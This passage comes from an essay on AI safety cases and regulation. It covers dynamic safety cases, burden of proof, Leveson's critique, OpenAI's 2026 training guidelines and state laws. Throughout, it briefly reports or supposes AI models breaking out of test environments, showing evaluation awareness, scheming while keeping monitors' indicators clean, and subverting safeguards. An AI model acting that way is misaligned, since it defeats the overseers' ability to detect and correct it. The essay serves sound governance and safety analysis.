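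This is some evidence that passing the tests is informative, because a test that no model ever fails may be unable to detect a bad one. But it does not give a detection rate, since outsiders know of one model that the tests stopped but not how many models with similar faults passed. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its result is informative if OpenAI corrected the cause of the bad behaviour, but much less so if training mainly taught the model what the tests measure. OpenAI had found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

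Withholding a model from the public also leaves the risk inside the company. In RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says that development should be safe everywhere, but that the company sets "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. Axios reports that a research model OpenAI used only internally was the main driver of the July break-in, so a stricter standard for public release would not have stopped the break-in.

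### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A developer that treats a safety case as finished at release may keep relying on it after its premises have become false. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed an alternative based on two ideas from the safety of self-driving vehicles. The first is to write the argument in a form that software can check, so that when a piece of evidence changes, the software can find every claim that depends on it. The second is to attach safety performance indicators to the claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, and a result beyond that limit shows that the claim may no longer hold. People then have to repair the argument or restrict the system. Cârlan and colleagues call this semi-automated because the software finds the affected claims but does not decide whether the model is still safe.

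An indicator for the claim that a test environment is isolated could count unapproved connections to the outside, with a limit of zero. An indicator for an aircraft could count fuel leaks, but the limit would be harder to choose. Suppose a fleet normally averages two leaks a month, which occur independently. A limit of three would cause a false alarm in about one month in seven. A limit of five would reduce this to about one month in 60, but if the true rate doubled to four leaks a month, the chance of an alarm in any given month would be only 21%.

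Warning signs came before the harm with both the Nimrod and OpenAI's test environments, so indicators could have helped if they had triggered a response. The Nimrod's open hazards were already a kind of indicator, far beyond any sensible limit, yet nobody grounded the aircraft.

Revising a safety case on a fixed schedule is simpler but can be much too slow. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to review the safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months. By comparison, Fable 5 was on the market for three days before the government intervened. OpenAI must also revise a report when further training changes a model's capabilities or when new connections to other systems increase the risk, which is more useful because it ties the revision to an event.

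### When the first failure is the catastrophe

Revising a safety claim after a failure works well when most of the harm would come from repeated failures. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, the system will have one accident a year for ten years, each costing £10 million. The expected loss is £10 million if nobody fixes the fault, but £1 million, or 90% less, if engineers fix it after the first accident. If instead the first accident would kill millions of people and there would be no second, fixing the fault afterwards would not reduce the expected loss.

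This is why a method that suits aircraft and ordinary software is not enough for the worst risks from AI. The method can still help if smaller failures come before the worst ones. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious, but OpenAI could investigate it, pause training and change its safeguards. A company may not get another warning if it ignores one like this, as the people responsible for the Nimrod ignored theirs.

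Some dangers, however, might not give a warning. A model waiting for a good opportunity to do great harm would keep every indicator within its limit until then, and weeks of public use without an incident are weak evidence about hidden goals. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the first version of the safety argument still has to be correct, especially for severe risks. Before release, a developer can learn only from failures it provokes itself under controlled conditions. OpenAI provoked such failures in the autumn of 2026, when its agents attacked its own research environments, though it had the models to do so before July.

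## Who must show what before a model is used

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If a model is presumed safe until somebody shows that it isn't, a safety case that nobody has refuted is enough, even if hardly anyone has tried. If the model is presumed unsafe, the developer must also show that attempts to refute the safety case would probably have exposed a flaw, and that there was good reason to trust the argument before those attempts. The second rule gives the developer a stronger reason to look for failures before release, because it cannot release the model without doing so.

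A lenient rule, which puts the burden of proof on critics, lets more unsafe models through, while a strict rule, which puts it on companies, holds back more safe ones. Suppose that companies want to release 100 models, of which 90 are safe, and that critics can find the fault in half of the ten unsafe ones. Under the lenient rule, the companies release 95 models, five of them unsafe. Under the strict rule, perhaps 60 safe models and one unsafe model meet the standard, and 30 safe ones are held back. Suppose, as before, that a safe release does £1 million of good and an unsafe one does £50 million of harm. The lenient rule then produces a net loss of £160 million, and the strict rule a net gain of £10 million. But if an unsafe release does only £5 million of harm, the lenient rule is better, with a net gain of £65 million against £55 million. A strict rule therefore makes most sense where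 an unsafe release would do a great deal of harm.

Another reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have better access to the evidence. They have the model, its training records and the staff who built it, so critics may be unable to prove a danger even when it exists. If critics have the burden, a developer can benefit from not looking for problems.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, complained that a company post about its approach to safety implied that people needed "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern (Fortune, 2025). This was his reading of the post, and OpenAI had not announced such a rule. By August 2026, the company was applying the opposite rule to at least one decision. It said its largest planned training run would stay on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security.

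### Leveson's objection

Giving developers the burden of proof encourages them to notice mainly the evidence that supports their case. Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, considers this confirmation bias a reason not to base regulation on safety cases at all. She studied safety cases after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing them as the remedy. In a 2014 message to a mailing list of safety engineers, titled *NYTimes*, she wrote that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, and that reviewers share the writers' bias.

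Leveson adds, in her slides *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, that somebody can always find a way to argue that a system is safe, whether it is or not. Her remedy is to have analysts look for ways the system could cause an accident. In her method, System Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts start with a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information those controllers get back. They then work out which limits on behaviour would prevent an accident, and search for situations in which the system would break them.

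Leveson's main example is a missile defence system. Analysts who had no stake in its approval looked for ways it could launch a missile by accident. They found so many that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as its designers intended, and the danger came from a case the software did not cover or from awkward timing between parts. A safety case that showed each component to be reliable would not have revealed these scenarios. This is good evidence that analysts who search for danger can find problems that other methods miss, though Leveson invented the method and doesn't compare the result with a well-run safety case.

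Leveson would also rely more on prescriptive rules, which tell a company what to do and leave it less choice about what to argue. Leveson claims that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the company does not select what to tell the regulator. That is true of a rule such as "fit two brakes", but less true of "carry out a hazard analysis", because the analyst still has to decide what counts as a hazard and when to stop looking.

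Leveson's practical objections may be harder to answer. A regulator who lets companies choose their own arguments has to be able to judge any argument they make. Norway had about 100 specialists checking 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Leveson also describes a European regulator who accepted companies' probability calculations because their systems had become too complex for the regulator to understand, and who had no answer when she asked how to tell whether the calculations were reasonable. AI regulators would be in a similar position, and they could not count on the developer to understand the system either.

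Leveson is less convincing about accident records. She points out that civil aviation uses prescriptive rules and has one of the best records, and her paper contrasts this with the much higher accident rates of offshore drilling, where some countries require safety cases. Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a "bold statement". Drilling for oil might well be more dangerous than flying, however the two are regulated. Leveson warns against using accident rates to compare countries' methods of regulation, and the same warning applies to comparing industries. She also concludes, fairly, that few objective studies have compared the two approaches.

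Leveson wants prescriptive rules to rest on historical precedent, but there is very little precedent for highly capable AI models.

### What a written case gives its critics

Defenders of safety cases accept part of the objection. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety engineers at the University of York, reject some of the criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as that companies only write a safety case after finishing the system. But they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

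Tracy White (2014), who had written several safety cases, replied to the critics in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*. White agreed that an author starts out intending to argue that the system is safe, but said the author can only claim what the evidence supports. That limit depends on somebody checking, because even a well-meaning author who wants to believe a claim will often think the evidence supports it.

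White had a better argument in the exchange with Leveson. Companies used to prescriptive rules, White wrote, tend to argue that a system is safe because they did *x*, *y* and *z*, without explaining why those steps are enough for that particular system. A safety case has to give that explanation, which a critic can then attack. If a company has only run a list of required tests, a critic can check whether it ran them but has no stated reasoning to examine. For instance, the outside team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming could attack the claim about human oversight because DeepMind had written it down.

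This reply also shows that Leveson's remedy is compatible with safety cases. A regulator could require the developer to write one and then pay a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) asks safety case writers to do some of this themselves by considering why a system may be unsafe. It also warns against waiting until development is over to write the case, because by then people are under pressure to show that the system is safe and it is too late to change the design. A separate team is the stronger safeguard, provided it has enough access and someone is required to act on its findings.

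### A case for the model or for the whole system

Buhl and colleagues want the developers of the most capable AI models to explain why their systems are safe enough both to develop and to deploy. They prefer safety cases to detailed government rules because a case can adapt as the technology changes and the developer is best placed to work out which precautions make sense. They concede that rules are cheaper to follow and easier to enforce, and that a government would need a body with the expertise to review the cases. AISI shares their general view and has published its sketches partly to find out what such cases would need to contain.

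Feakins and colleagues support the aim but think that AI researchers have dropped much of what makes a safety case useful. The usual argument for adopting safety cases is that other dangerous industries already use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that if AI developers keep the name but leave out the methods, those industries' experience is no longer a reason to trust the AI version. There is also little firm evidence that safety cases made those industries safer, which further weakens the usual argument.

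In established practice, engineers work on the safety case from the start of a project until they retire the system, and the case can change what they build. For an AI model, this might mean changing the training data so that the model learns less about biological weapons. Managers might also ask, before anyone builds a new kind of model, whether the people monitoring it will be able to see its reasoning. A company that starts its safety case after training can no longer make these choices easily. Buhl and colleagues mentioned such steps, so the criticism that AI safety cases start too late applies more to later sketches, most of which deal with deployment.

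Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting the work into separate cases, such as one for the early stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They think arguments about a company's organization and culture matter more as models become more capable and harder to understand, whereas researchers at AISI have suggested that these arguments matter mainly for less capable systems. OpenAI's experience supports Feakins and colleagues, since whether anyone had switched on the monitors before the July break-in depended on how the company worked.

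Habli and other researchers at York take the idea further with the BIG argument, short for balanced, integrated and grounded. It is balanced because it considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. It integrates the social and technical sides of the argument, and it is grounded in established safety practice, which always considers a system in its setting. A general verdict that a model is "safe" would be of little use to a hospital that wants it to suggest drug doses. Leveson, who disagrees with the York researchers about much else, likewise argues that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe.

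This is right about most accidents, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot write a case for every product that customers might build. One solution is for the developer to supply a case about the model, stating its limits and assumptions, which each customer would use as one part of a case about the whole product. Barrett and colleagues tried this with a fictional robot maker, RobotCorp, which wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They concluded that customers would benefit from such component cases, but that the leading developers do not make them available. A customer who must show that the product is safe would then lack evidence that only the developer can provide.

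The developer would still need its own case for risks that the customer's precautions do not affect. For example, a thief could steal the model and remove its safeguards.

### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

A company can meet every requirement on paper even if the person who approves the model does not understand the safety case. Barrett and colleagues worry about this and have developed a way for decision-makers to show that they understand the case.

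Each decision-maker would write a personal understanding statement, a small safety case whose top claim is that "my understanding is sufficient" for the decision. It covers four subjects:

- the argument that the system is safe;
- the system and its surroundings;
- the decision and its consequences;
- the reasons for looking at the decision in this way and not another.

For each of these, the person has to explain, reason, predict, challenge the account and revise it, which gives 20 combinations to test. To test prediction, an assessor might ask an executive what would happen if the monitoring system failed for an hour. Someone who had only read the summary would probably struggle to answer. The statement also lists what the person does not understand and whether it matters.

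Barrett and colleagues devised tests for all four subjects and all five abilities but have not yet given them to anyone, so nobody knows whether high scorers make better decisions or whether executives would simply learn to pass. The exercise was also useful because working out what someone would need to understand led the team to change the imaginary company's system, its safety case and the decision itself.

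Such a test has little effect unless failing it has consequences. If a decision-maker admits to not understanding an important part of the case, a strict burden of proof delays the release, while a lenient one lets it go ahead with the admission on file.

### Whether companies could meet a high standard

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies could meet a strict burden of proof for the most dangerous systems. In 2025 he considered a safety case that would show that a company's total chance of causing an existential catastrophe was below about 0.25%. He estimated a less than 20% chance that companies would manage to make such a case if AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work arrived within four years.

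Greenblatt had two main reasons. Such a case would have to show that the world's most capable state hackers could not steal the model, and he thought no company was likely to achieve that level of security in time. It would also have to rule out scheming. Even if almost all the evidence were favorable, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance of scheming only to about 3%. Even if scheming were the only danger, other safeguards would then have to cut the risk to a twelfth of that to reach 0.25%.

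These figures are one person's judgement, and someone who starts with a lower estimate for scheming will find the standard easier to meet. But Greenblatt also argued, independently of the figures, that a model can be safe without anyone being able to demonstrate it. Even if 80 in 100 models are safe, developers may be able to prove it for very few of them. A strict rule might therefore hold back most safe models for years.

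Greenblatt did not expect companies to accept this voluntarily, because a company that stopped for years would fall behind its rivals. He did not want the more responsible companies to stop on their own either, since they could use their position to reduce the danger from the others. He thought a test was much less valuable if a good result would count towards a safety case but a bad one would change nothing. According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt also worries that writing safety cases harms how people think, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Leveson makes a similar objection. Feakins and colleagues answer that making a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

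Since then, OpenAI has paused training and cancelled a release, so companies will sometimes accept a delay. Most of these delays lasted weeks, but Greenblatt was writing about delays of many years. He thought governments or an agreement among all the leading companies would probably have to impose a pause of that length.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In late September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that ask for a safety argument before training as well as before release. They cover reinforcement learning, which may have encouraged some of the behaviour behind the July break-in. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documents should be required before any such training of its most advanced models continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation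 or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover a model's later use, inside or outside the company.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines"), describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes an argument covering how it trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it.
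2. Another team member writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the argument. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the training run.
4. During training, the run stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

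The dissent applies a version of Leveson's remedy to the argument itself. The automatic stop puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, because an alert counts as a real danger until someone shows that it is false.

The veto moves the burden in the same direction. Suppose that three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of recognizing an unsound argument. If any one of them can veto, they will stop the argument 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% under a majority vote. But if each reviewer also has a 10% chance of rejecting a sound argument, the veto will stop 27% of sound runs, compared with about 3% under a majority vote. In practice, three executives at one company will have read the same documents and felt the same commercial pressure, so their chance of catching an unsound argument is probably lower than 87.5%.

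The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would therefore give vetoes to board members and technical staff as well. thezvi thinks following all the guidelines would be a great improvement but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One concern is that OpenAI relies on a list of risks that may be incomplete. Another is that the guidelines do not count it as an incident when a model tries to misbehave and the safeguards stop it. A record of only successful escapes would be weak evidence about whether a model is inclined to escape.

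thezvi also quotes a sharper objection from Sean Heelan, who thinks that OpenAI starts from the position that training must happen and then tries to minimize incidents. Heelan says that the public expects a guarantee that training will not interfere with other businesses, and that if this is hard to give, it is the company's problem. thezvi replies that some interference may be acceptable if the damage is limited and OpenAI pays for it, but that unlimited damage is a different matter. This seems a sensible place to draw the line, since compensation is of no use after a large enough catastrophe.

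By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and again before its release to the public. Earlier that week it had also signed agreements with four outside organizations, whose work it described as "complementing our safety cases". According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims:

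- training did not reward models for subverting safeguards;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The last of these affects how much weight the others deserve, since a clean internal record is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed most attempts. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

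### What the law requires

OpenAI wrote the September guidelines for itself and can change them. American state laws create duties that a company cannot drop, but these duties stop short of a safety case:

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
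| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

A safety framework sets out how a company intends to assess and limit risk in general, while a safety case has to argue that one system is safe enough. A company could publish a vague framework, follow it exactly and still release a dangerous model. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, which comes somewhat closer to a safety case. But a summary of test results can leave out the argument connecting them to a conclusion, and developers do not need the state's approval before release. Audits can reveal whether a company keeps its promises, but this helps only if the promises are strict enough.

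The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires something much more like a safety case, though it does not use the name. Companies can choose to sign the code as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs has to report why it considers a model's most serious risks acceptable, and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. The company first judges for itself whether the justification is good enough, whereas the operator of a British offshore platform needs the regulator to accept its case.

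In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets the Californian law and the European code. The risk assessments described there apply to models OpenAI has released to the public, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model evades human oversight. The framework therefore does not cover much of the training that the September guidelines are meant to control.
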